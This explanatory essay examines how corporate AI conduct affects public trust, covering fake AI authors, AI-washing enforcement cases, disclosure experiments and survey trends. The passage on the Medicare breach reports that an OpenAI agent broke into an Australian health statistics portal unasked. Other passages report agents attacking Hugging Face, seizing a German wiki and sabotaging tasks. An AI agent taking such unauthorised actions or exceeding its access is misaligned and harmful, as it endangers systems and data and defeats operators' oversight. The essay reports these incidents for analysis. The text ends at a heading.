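Bad experiences may affect trust more than good ones. Dogan Gursoy, a professor of hospitality management at Washington State University, told Tulfo about research suggesting that people expect a machine to be free of human error and quickly lose trust when it makes a mistake. The effect depends on how often this happens. Google's summaries gave about six good answers per mistake in October 2025 and ten in February 2026. If one noticed mistake cancels out eight good answers, a user who noticed every mistake would have lost trust in the older version and gained trust in the newer one. A user who noticed only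 half of the mistakes, and took the rest for good answers, would have seen about 12 good answers per mistake even with the older version, so their trust would have risen.

Some mistakes also matter more than others. Google's summaries gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, which few people would hold against AI for long, but someone who missed an election because of a chatbot might never trust one again. However, participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues reacted too little to both errors and successes, which is evidence against the idea that a single error destroys trust.

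Even if good answers improve people's opinion of the chatbot they use, they may do little to improve opinions of AI material from companies, where good work often goes unnoticed. An institution can get credit for good AI work if people know that AI produced it. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in which users rated a well-sourced AI voter guide as accurate and trustworthy. Because the ratings were of the guide, they do not show whether it improved users' opinion of AI.

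## What do deception and concealment by companies do to trust in AI?

People trust a person or company less after learning that it used AI, and even less when someone else exposes it. The experiments behind this finding measured trust in whoever used the AI, so they don't show whether deception makes people think worse of AI itself.

Companies deceive people about AI mainly by passing off its work as human, exaggerating what it can do, or concealing that it has misbehaved. The last of these gives the public the best reason to distrust the technology, because it hides information about how AI behaves.

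### AI passed off as human

On 27 November 2023, the technology site Futurism reported that the American magazine *Sports Illustrated* had published articles by people who did not seem to exist. According to KTVZ's *Sports Illustrated deletes articles published under fake author names*, Futurism could find no trace of these authors outside the magazine's website, and their portraits were for sale on online marketplaces for AI-made headshots. While Futurism was investigating, some of the authors disappeared from the magazine's site, and their articles then reappeared under other names that also seemed to be invented.

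The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, denied that AI had written the articles. According to a statement reproduced by Awful Announcing, they were product reviews from an outside supplier, AdVon Commerce, which had assured Arena that humans wrote and edited all of them. *Sports Illustrated* said AdVon's writers had used pen names, which it did not condone. Fortune (2023) reports that the magazine removed the articles and ended the partnership. Futurism's unnamed sources insisted that AI had written at least some of the text. The use of fake portraits is well established, but whether AI wrote any of the articles is still disputed.

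The magazine showed readers authors who were not real, which would have been a fair cause for complaint even if a person had written every word. The union representing the magazine's own journalists made the same complaint, saying it deplored being associated with something "so disrespectful to our readers", TheWrap reports. Publishers invented authors long before AI, but giving one a face used to require a photograph of a real person. The episode provides little evidence about AI's accuracy, but it does suggest that AI makes this kind of deception easier, so it is reasonable to expect more harm from AI.

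Wang and Laufer treat the scandal as a case of spillover because other media companies that used AI, such as BuzzFeed, then faced scrutiny that their own practices may not have warranted. They describe a similar case from 2024, in which a charity in Chengdu, China, illustrated its appeals with AI-generated pictures of beneficiaries and presented them as real people. Journalists and watchdogs then began to check other charities' appeals. In both cases people questioned other organisations, but nobody measured whether readers or donors trusted those organisations less, and a check can also clear an honest charity.

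### AI washing

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024. It found that Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed to use AI and its clients' data to choose investments when it could not do so. It also found that another adviser, Global Predictions, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid a combined $400,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

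In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer. The FTC said the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Three other cases were against businesses that allegedly promised customers that AI would help them earn easy income from online shops.

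The fifth company, Rytr, offered a tool that could write fake customer reviews. The FTC's complaint was about what customers might do with the tool, not about exaggerated claims for it. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr after concluding that the original complaint did not meet the law's requirements. Enforcement against AI deception therefore depends partly on who runs the agency, though the cases over false claims have been less controversial.

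Two cases from 2025 show how far AI products can fall short of what companies claim. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for drive-through orders and said it removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found in January 2025 that most orders had needed human help. It ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine, partly because the company was short of money. In August 2025 the FTC completed a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text, and the settlement bars Workado from making such claims without evidence.

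Unlike other misuse, AI washing probably raises trust in AI until somebody exposes it. A restaurant owner who believed Presto would have overestimated what AI could do in 2022. Learning the truth would make that estimate lower but more accurate, and it might reassure workers who take orders. The Delphia case reveals even less about AI because the firm did not have the system it described. Its clients learned that the firm had misled them, but not how well AI picks shares.

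Deception by one company could make people more sceptical of everyone who advertises AI. Wang and Laufer write that when the FTC sued Air AI over exaggerated claims about what its customers would earn, press coverage and public comment turned to other AI firms that made similar promises. They argue that companies that present themselves as AI-driven share an identity, so a scandal at one reminds people of the others. Some of this suspicion would be healthy, because a buyer who asks the next vendor for test results is less likely to lose money.

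### The Medicare breach

The clearest recent example of a withheld incident began before dawn on 19 June 2026 in Canberra (18 June in the United States). An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

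OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and that the company had seen no sign of access to patients' records. It also offered to brief the agency's security staff.

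Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had notified it in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor". He said the files contained only aggregated statistics and no personal medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

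OpenAI says it did not know about the breach for most of that time. It says it found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, which it began doing because other OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed report, and now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

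The released documents broadly support this account. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and the company sent its email 29 days after that. The company could have withheld the news only during those 29 days, because it cannot disclose what it has not noticed. The first 54 days raise a different worry, that one of the world's leading developers did not know what its own agent had done.

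The Australian government was not especially quick either. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Information Age reports that government staff worried in the meantime that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Officials had reasons to wait, since they were confirming and repairing the weakness and were not sure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its own delay.

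Prime Minister Albanese soon softened his tone after the apology, saying that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach came to light, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry, acknowledged that there was "work to do to rebuild trust", and promised to report future incidents immediately, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

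### What a hidden incident reveals about AI

Australian ministers complained about both the delay and the break-in. The delay was OpenAI's decision, and another developer might have called in August. The break-in was more worrying as evidence about AI. ABC News reports that Marles compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence and stressed that nobody had asked it to. Any developer that trains its models in a similar way might produce an agent that breaks rules to finish a task, so it is reasonable for people to generalise from the break-in. In the experiments by Manoli and colleagues, a single AI assistant's sabotage lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, at least for a few minutes.

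Concealment also reduces trust in AI because, once discovered, it gives people reason to think there are more incidents they have not heard about. Suppose a reader knows of two cases in which an AI agent broke into a computer system, and assumes that companies report every such case. If the reader then learns that companies report only half of them, the best estimate of the true number doubles to four. The reader now has good reason to think that the agents were always more dangerous than they seemed. An incident that a company hides and that later comes out can therefore reduce trust in AI more than the same incident would have if the company had announced it at once.

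A similar case had become public only weeks before. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, a website that its readers can edit. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but this does not fully address the accusation, which was about executives. In September, the company announced a new framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour by its agents.

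A fall in Australians' trust after September would be hard to attribute to the breach. Their distrust of OpenAI was already growing before the news came out, according to Roy Morgan's brand survey, *Bunnings is Australia's most trusted brand*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that Australians were also arguing about data centres and copyright law. In the closest precedent, regulators accused the robotaxi company Cruise of hiding details of a crash, and the share of American drivers afraid of self-driving cars did not rise in the next national survey.

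Researchers could isolate the effect of the concealment by describing the Medicare breach to two groups of people and telling only one group about the delay in disclosing it. If that group trusted OpenAI less than the other group did, but trusted AI just as much, the concealment would have reduced trust only in the company.

### The penalty for admitting it

If hiding AI is risky, honesty might seem the obvious policy. But Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who admit to using AI also lose trust. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, covering tasks from writing and data analysis to art. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

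- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertising disclosed the use of AI.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after the designer disclosed it.

These percentages describe how far trust fell, so they do not mean that 16% of the students stopped trusting the professor. Most participants may have become slightly warier, or a minority much warier.

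Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked its output. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Ober reports that even participants who knew a good deal about AI and used it often trusted the discloser less.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to legitimacy, or people's sense that someone is doing a job in a proper and accepted way. A student may expect a professor to read an essay personally, and feel let down by AI grading even if the mark is fair. This fits one of their odder findings, that the penalty remained when people knew about the AI before the disclosure. If disclosure mattered only because it provided new information, it should have made no difference to these people. Perhaps an explicit statement draws attention to the broken expectation,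 or suggests that the discloser thinks there is something to confess.

It might also explain why Delphia and Presto boasted about AI when other companies lose trust by admitting they use it. Drive-through customers don't expect to order face to face, and an investor may hope that a machine will notice patterns that people miss. In such cases, AI is what the customer wants to buy. But people expect a human to have worked on an advertisement, an essay mark or a logo, so using AI looks like a shortcut.

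### When hiding AI pays

Schilke and Reimann also compared disclosure with exposure by a third party, and found that exposure reduced trust more. Schilke told Ober that exposure was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

A company that cares only about its own reputation may still do better to hide its use of AI, because it may never be caught. Let *a* be the trust it loses by admitting to AI, *e* the larger amount it loses if somebody exposes it, and *q* the chance of exposure. The company loses *a* for certain if it admits to AI and *q* × *e* on average if it hides it, so hiding loses less trust whenever *q* is less than *a* / *e*. If exposure loses twice as much trust as admission, hiding is better for the company when the chance of exposure is below one half. If exposure loses three times as much, the chance has to be below one third.

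This leaves out the law, the company's ethics and any effect on others. If exposing one publisher also makes readers suspicious of its competitors, those competitors are harmed too, and the publisher has no reason to take that harm into account. Companies will then hide their use of AI more often than is good for them as a group. Tirole's theory of collective reputation describes the same problem, in which members of a group get too little credit for behaving well to make it worthwhile.

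Companies can be much more tempted to conceal their use of AI when sales are at stake. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as skilled employees, but purchases fell by about 80% when the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine. The chatbot was equally capable in both cases, but customers who knew it was a machine were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable. A company that considered only these figures would not disclose the chatbot, and customers could not object because they would not know they were talking to one.

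If customers could check companies' claims about AI use, they could defeat this strategy by treating silence as an admission. Companies that use no AI would then have a reason to say so. But such claims are hard to check. *Sports Illustrated* had its supplier's assurance that humans had written the reviews, and that did not settle whether they had. Detection software is not dependable either, as Workado's 53% shows. When a detector is wrong, even a writer who never used AI can suffer the exposure penalty.

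In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann describe the same dilemma, in which people can disclose that they use AI and risk a backlash, or stay silent and risk exposure later. They do not know whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI becomes more common. If it does, people will have less reason to hide their use of AI, even if no one enforces honesty.

### Where disclosure does less harm

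Other studies have also found that disclosure lowers trust, though the results depend on the setting. *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, which shares two authors with *Algorithmic Transference*, reports two experiments on news from AI. The Darden School of Business explains that people might have considered a machine less trustworthy than a journalist because it lacks empathy and moral judgement, or might have considered it less biased. The experiments supported the first possibility, as participants were less inclined to believe headlines they thought AI had written, even when the headlines were true.

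That was in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The British labelling experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt two years later found only a small penalty. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon reported in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2024) that Americans trusted news organisations less when articles carried an AI label, but did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The loss of trust largely disappeared when the article also listed its sources, so readers may mind AI less when they can see what an article is based on.

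Disclosure can even help a company when its AI is about to fail. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2022), in *Trust me, I'm a bot*, tested customer-service chatbots and found that disclosing that the chatbot was a machine reduced trust when the service mattered greatly to the customer. When the chatbot could not solve the problem, however, customers who knew it was a chatbot were more likely to stay with the company. They may have blamed the limits of AI for the failure, whereas the others thought they had dealt with an incompetent employee.

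When Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, though it did not vanish. Luo and colleagues also found a weaker effect among customers with experience of AI. These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because the researchers could not randomly assign people's attitudes or experience.

### Trust in the user and trust in AI

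Schilke and Reimann's participants rated the professor, the firm or the designer. None of the three headline results measures trust in AI, so the 18% fall is not evidence that corporate use of AI gives the technology a bad name. The influence could well run the other way, with existing distrust of AI making people think less of anyone who relies on it. That would fit the smaller penalty among people who think AI is accurate.

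The firm in the advertising experiment also did nothing deceptive; it lost trust by telling the truth. The experiments on exposure come closer to a corporate scandal, but they too measured trust in the person or organisation that had used AI, rather than in AI itself. Someone who catches a designer passing off AI pictures as hand-drawn might conclude that the designer is dishonest but that AI draws very well.

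A fairer test of concealment would show people the same piece of work from a company and vary only what they learn about it: that no AI was involved, that the company disclosed its use of AI, or that a journalist exposed its hidden use of AI. Participants would rate both the company and AI itself. If AI's rating were the same after disclosure and exposure, the dishonesty would have done no extra harm to trust in the technology. A lower rating after exposure would mean that companies which hide their use of AI damage its reputation for others as well.

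## Is corporate conduct the cause of public distrust of AI?

Corporate conduct is probably one cause of public distrust of AI, but nobody has shown that it is the main one. A company's behaviour clearly affects trust in that company, and people who distrust businesses that use AI also tend to see less benefit in the technology. It is much harder to show that distrust spreads from companies to AI itself. The biggest recorded jump in Americans' concern about AI came in 2023, before most of the well-known scandals.

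### The case against the companies

The argument that companies are to blame can be put in four steps:

1. Companies have repeatedly used AI in ways that many people judge harmful, careless or dishonest, and the public has heard about it.
2. People generalise from one AI system to others, especially from bad news.
3. People who distrust the companies also distrust AI, and the two attitudes rise and fall together.
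4. Distrust of AI would therefore be much lower if companies had behaved better.

The misconduct is well documented. Newspapers have listed books that do not exist, sellers have exaggerated what their AI could do, and OpenAI waited 29 days to report a break-in it knew about. It is less certain how much of this the public has heard about, because pollsters seldom ask about specific incidents.

There is decent evidence that people generalise from one AI to others. In experiments, participants who read about one AI's sabotage thought worse of AIs in general, at least for a few minutes. Bad news may also affect trust more than good news does. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) cites 1993 research by Slovic in which negative events involving nuclear energy affected trust much more than positive ones did.

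Attitudes to AI and to the companies have also moved roughly together. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share who at least somewhat trust businesses to use AI responsibly rose until 2025, then fell from 31% to 27%. In one year, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, and the share of them with no trust at all in businesses rose from 29% to 41%.

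However, distrust of AI does not track distrust of business perfectly. Americans trusted businesses somewhat more in 2026 than in 2023, but almost as many thought AI did more harm than good. If distrust of business were the main cause of that view, the share of people holding it should have stayed lower.

Even a perfect match would not prove that corporate conduct causes public distrust of AI, because that claim is about what people would think if companies had behaved differently. Distrust could also be spreading from AI to the companies, or have another source.

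### Direct tests of company reputation

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) aimed to link trust in AI to the reputation of the organisations behind it. In February 2024 they asked 600 people in Singapore to each grade 40 short descriptions of fictional AI companies. They treated each person's first 13 grades as practice, which left 16,200 to analyse.

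Each description combined five traits, each with a good, a middling and a poor version. On transparency, for example, the company gave full, selective or no explanations of how its AI worked. A company with the poor version of every trait would get a grade of about 2.9. The table shows how much the better versions added to that grade.

| Trait | Middling version | Good version |
| --- | --- | --- |
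| Transparency | +0.87 | +1.82 |
| Benevolence (considers the benefits to society and listens to customers) | +0.69 | +1.52 |
| Following outside standards | +0.47 | +0.62 |
| Quality of training data | +0.43 | +0.02 |
| Reliability (range of situations the AI can handle) | +0.12 | +0.14 |

Only the 0.02 effect could easily be due to chance. Because the researchers varied the descriptions themselves, the results show causation, not just correlation. People cared far more about how open and considerate a company was than about how much its AI could do. This supports the idea that conduct matters, but none of the fictional companies had done anything scandalous, and the sample probably had too many students.

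The grades measured trust in the company, so they cannot show whether its conduct affected trust in AI. Prissé and colleagues asked participants afterwards how much they trusted ten uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who scored a point higher gave companies grades about 0.35 higher, but this is only a correlation. Everyone had already graded a mixture of good and bad companies, so the study had no comparison group to show whether reading about the bad ones affected trust in AI.

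In *Support for Businesses' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Tam, Kim and Gong (2025) address the question more directly but have weaker evidence about causes. In September 2024 they surveyed 420 Australians, chosen to match the population by age and gender. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 5. One statement measuring trust was "Businesses are responsible and reliable in their use of AI", and one measuring distrust was "Businesses use AI in a deceptive and fraudulent way". Other statements concerned whether products containing AI could improve people's health, save them time or make them more productive.

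People who trusted businesses more also saw more benefit in AI. Holding the model's other variables constant, people one standard deviation higher in trust tended to be about 0.7 standard deviations higher in perceived benefits (standardised coefficient 0.715). The coefficient for distrust was only −0.084, so people who believed that businesses exploit and deceive customers with AI saw only slightly less benefit in the technology. This link would probably be stronger if misconduct were the main reason people think badly of AI. However, the trust and distrust items overlap, and the trust coefficient may include most of their shared influence.

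These coefficients are correlations from one survey. Tam and colleagues used a structural equation model, in which researchers decide which attitudes influence which others and a computer estimates the strength of each link. They assumed that trust in businesses leads people to see benefits in AI, and the model does not test the reverse. General faith in technology predicted both trust in businesses (0.348) and perceived benefits (0.189), so part of the link between them comes from some people being keener on technology.

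*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports an experiment that used news coverage of a real scandal. The researchers surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in March 2023 and invited them back ten days later. Some then read coverage of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The others read about the ordinary business of a well-known retailer. The 3,986 people who completed both surveys also rated their support for regulating technology companies on a five-point scale.

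Reading about the scandal raised support for regulation in all four countries, including by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. Anger accounted for part of the increase. The experiment shows that coverage of corporate misconduct can shift opinion about an industry, even when the scandal is five years old. But Culpepper and colleagues did not ask about AI, and someone may want stricter rules for Facebook without trusting AI any less.

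Outside self-driving cars, no published study appears to have measured trust in AI among the same people before and after a corporate AI scandal, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The surveys around self-driving crashes do not fill it because they cannot separate the effect of a company's conduct from the effect of the crash.

### Does the distrust start with AI?

People who dislike a technology have reason to distrust whoever sells it. Someone who thinks image generators steal from artists will probably think badly of any company that uses one, however carefully it checks the pictures. This could explain the correlations in Singapore and Australia, as well as GlobeScan's finding that people rated AI companies below technology companies in general.

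Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used three sets of survey data from the British public to compare two accounts of how trust relates to acceptance of genetically modified (GM) food. In the first, which they call a causal chain, people who trust the regulation of GM food see less risk and more benefit in the food, and therefore find it acceptable. In the second, the associationist view, people's trust and their opinion of the risks both express their overall feeling about GM food.

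The two accounts predict different patterns in survey answers. If trust affects acceptance only by changing how people see the risks and benefits, trusting people should be no more accepting than distrustful people who see the same risks and benefits. If people's overall verdict on the food shapes both their trust and their view of its risks and benefits, trust should be only weakly related to perceived risk among people who are equally accepting. Surveys can test both predictions, though less conclusively than experiments.

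The results favoured the associationist view. According to the abstract of *Trust in risk regulation*, trust was "an expression or indicator of the acceptability of GM food" and did not determine it. General feeling also explained much of the connection between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance.

If AI is similar, a company that behaves better may gain little trust from people who already dislike the technology, and low confidence in AI companies may mostly reflect dislike of AI. But the study tested a slightly different relationship, because it concerned trust in regulation rather than in companies like Monsanto. It also does not show where the overall feeling came from. Early scandals could have made people dislike a technology, and that dislike could later have shaped their opinions of every company selling it. Corporate conduct would then be the original cause, even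 if today's distrust of companies results mostly from dislike of the technology.

### What else could explain it?

If corporate misconduct is the main cause of distrust in AI, distrust should rise after scandals, mainly among people who have heard of them, and it should rise in both political parties. Each rival explanation predicts a different pattern.

When a striking new AI system appears, fear of AI's growing abilities should rise in many countries at once, regardless of how companies there behave. Something like this happened in 2023. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. The share who found it "not acceptable at all" to use AI in various decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone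 to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Americans also became more concerned about AI over nearly the same period. A shared shock explains the changes in both countries better than separate scandals in each would, though the Swiss study cannot prove that ChatGPT was responsible.

The same explanation is less convincing after 2023. AI improved greatly over the next two years, but the share of Americans who thought it did more harm than good fell by only nine percentage points. Perhaps many people did not notice the improvement. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 the share who thought AI was worse than people at driving fell by only seven points, and the share who thought it gave worse medical advice fell by five. Most of those who changed their minds now considered AI about as good as people, not better.

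Developers' warnings about AI should have the most effect soon after they make headlines, and on people who follow the news. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The timing fits the jump in concern. But the Swiss surveys were conducted before ChatGPT's release and after the warning, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. Pew's American surveys can't either, because the first came only weeks after ChatGPT's release, before most people had tried it. Americans also became less negative while executives were still issuing warnings. Any distrust of AI that the warnings did cause would come from believing what companies say about it, which is nearly the opposite of distrusting the companies.

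If a general loss of trust in institutions explains distrust of AI, trust should decline slowly, in governments as well as companies, and people should distrust AI more in countries where they trust institutions less. This loss of trust may explain part of the level of distrust. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* finds that people have low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often little more trust in governments. It also notes that people in China and India tend to be more positive about AI. Surveys usually record high trust in government in both countries, although people in China may not always feel free to answer honestly. But a slow decline cannot explain why Americans' concern about AI rose by 14 points in about eight months and then levelled off, or why AI companies do worse than other technology companies.

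If partisanship drives distrust of AI, the parties should move apart, or trade places when the presidency changes hands. Since 2023 Pew has found Democrats becoming more concerned about AI and Republicans less concerned. Corporate scandals are unlikely to have caused that split, because the Cambridge Analytica coverage affected the left and the right about equally in the experiment by Culpepper and colleagues. But partisanship does not fully explain distrust either. Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, while a Republican was president. This was the largest drop of any political group in Gallup's survey. US partisanship also cannot explain concern about AI in Switzerland.

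If media coverage causes distrust of AI, people who see more of it, or more negative stories, should become more negative. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the Netherlands in 2023 by surveying the same people repeatedly, asking which news outlets they used, and measuring the tone of 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from those outlets. People who saw more coverage learned about ChatGPT sooner. The study's statistical model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure would hear of it between one survey and the next, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But neither the amount nor the tone of the coverage changed whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse, and opinion became slightly more positive over the year.

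This is good evidence that the Dutch press did not talk its readers into distrusting ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about the effect of scandals, because the tone of the coverage barely changed and the negative share of sentences about ChatGPT fell. Many participants also dropped out of the study. Coverage and corporate conduct are not entirely separate explanations for distrust, since most people can learn what a company did only through the media.

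Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI, has grown sharply in the United States. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, describes a Politico survey in which 41% of adults would oppose one within three miles of home, up from 28% in January 2026. If data centres were turning people against AI, distrust should have risen mainly in 2026 and mostly near planned sites. National polls cannot show whether it rose more near those sites, and the timing fits only partly. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and some of that rise may have come before data centres became so unpopular. People can also like AI but object to the noise and electricity prices, or oppose a data centre because they already dislike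 AI.

Personal experience seems more likely to reduce distrust than to cause it. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 934 people, found more trust among those who used AI often and for more purposes. This is a correlation, and people who trust AI have more reason to use it. But using generative AI made people more positive in the British experiment in which researchers chose who would use it. Still, experience does not seem to be the main influence on trust in America. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, yet distrust has not fallen. Young Americans use AI a great deal and have become the most negative about it.

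Corporate conduct looks most plausible as a cause of the change in young people's views. According to Gallup, the proportion of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while their trust in businesses fell sharply. Many of them are looking for a first job, so news that employers are giving entry-level work to AI could turn them against both the employers and the technology. But Gallup's figures also fit another explanation, which is that young people are worried because AI can now do more of the work that beginners used to do. That would give them reason to worry even if every employer were honest and considerate.

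### A study that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the effect of a company's misconduct from that of AI's failure if they prepared before the next scandal. They would first recruit about 3,300 adults and measure their trust in AI. For this they could use Cheng and colleagues' questions on how far people agree that AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. They would measure trust in AI companies with a separate question. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes an American survey that made the same distinction.

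When a company's AI next failed in a newsworthy way, the researchers would act within a day or two, before most people had heard. They would randomly give each participant one of three articles:

- a report of the failure that includes the company's misconduct, such as skipping safety checks or hiding the problem;
- the same report without the misconduct, so that readers learn only that the AI failed;
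- an article about the company's ordinary business.

Readers of the second article would be the main comparison group. The study would measure each person's trust in AI a month later and compare it with their earlier answers. If those who learned of the misconduct trusted AI less than those who read only about the failure, the company's conduct would have damaged the technology's reputation. If both groups lost the same amount of trust compared with readers of the third article, the failure itself would be the cause. The misconduct might also lower trust in the company but not in AI. Random assignment would rule out reverse causation.

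The study is affordable. It would need about 800 people in each group, or 2,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between participants' earlier and later answers. About 28% of participants in the Cambridge Analytica study did not return for the second survey, so recruiting 3,300 people would leave roughly enough after a similar loss.

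The researchers could then estimate how much scandals contribute to distrust across the country by asking a separate national sample whether they had heard of the case. If learning about the misconduct lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations and 30% of adults had heard of it, average trust would fall by 0.03 standard deviations. Ten such scandals would lower it by 0.3, but only if the effects lasted and added up, so the researchers should keep surveying the original participants for at least a year. Some of the comparison group would learn of the misconduct elsewhere by then, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

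## Can companies or regulators contain the damage?

Companies and regulators can probably contain some of the damage, but the best evidence comes from another industry, chemicals. After American chemical companies set up a joint safety programme, one company's accidents no longer seemed to hurt the others' share prices. But members did not cut pollution faster than other companies, so the programme may have improved the industry's reputation more than its conduct. Audits and disclosure laws could do better, but only if outsiders can check what companies do and penalise those that fail.

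### Why carelessness can pay

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) calls the reputation that companies share a "reputation commons". The idea comes from shared resources such as fishing grounds. Each crew keeps all of its extra catch, but every crew loses when the fish run out, so each has a reason to overfish. Similarly, a company that publishes unchecked AI work keeps the money it saves, but everyone who sells or uses AI shares the harm if the public comes to distrust the technology.

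Suppose a company could save $2 million by not checking its AI's output, but would lose $0.5 million of business from disappointed customers. Lower trust in AI would cost the AI industry another $10 million. A company with 5% of the industry's business would bear $0.5 million of that shared loss and still come out $1 million ahead, while the rest of the industry lost $9.5 million. A company with 20% would bear $2 million and end up $0.5 million worse off, so it would have a reason to keep checking.

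The biggest developers therefore have the most to gain from protecting AI's reputation. A local newspaper has almost nothing to gain because its share of the AI business is close to zero. Yet newspapers, consultants and other deployers were responsible for many of the best-known failures.

### What the word "AI" costs sellers

AI's poor reputation does seem to hurt sellers. In six experiments, the marketing researcher Mesut Cicek and colleagues showed people descriptions of goods and services, some of which mentioned AI. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports that products described as using AI were consistently less popular among the more than 1,000 American adults who took part.

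In one experiment, about 300 people read about either an "AI-powered TV" or a "new technology TV", according to CX Dive. Those who read the AI version were less willing to buy the TV. When the researchers repeated the test with a car and about 200 people, the difference was larger.

Cicek and colleagues attribute the result to emotional trust, which roughly means how comfortable people feel relying on something. Mentioning AI lowered this trust, and people with less of it were less inclined to buy. The effect was stronger for products that seem risky, so it was larger for an AI service that diagnoses illness than for AI customer service.

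A general dislike of new technology cannot explain the television result, because both descriptions promised something new. But Bruce Temkin, a consultant, suggested to CX Dive that people may expect anything labelled AI to be complicated. Participants also stated their intentions without spending any money. Above all, they read nothing about corporate misconduct, so the experiments cannot show that other companies' behaviour had made them wary.

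A seller can avoid this problem by not mentioning AI. But if careful sellers do that, a larger share of the products still labelled AI will come from companies that exaggerate or do not care about their reputation, and the label will deserve more distrust.

### Can one company stand apart?

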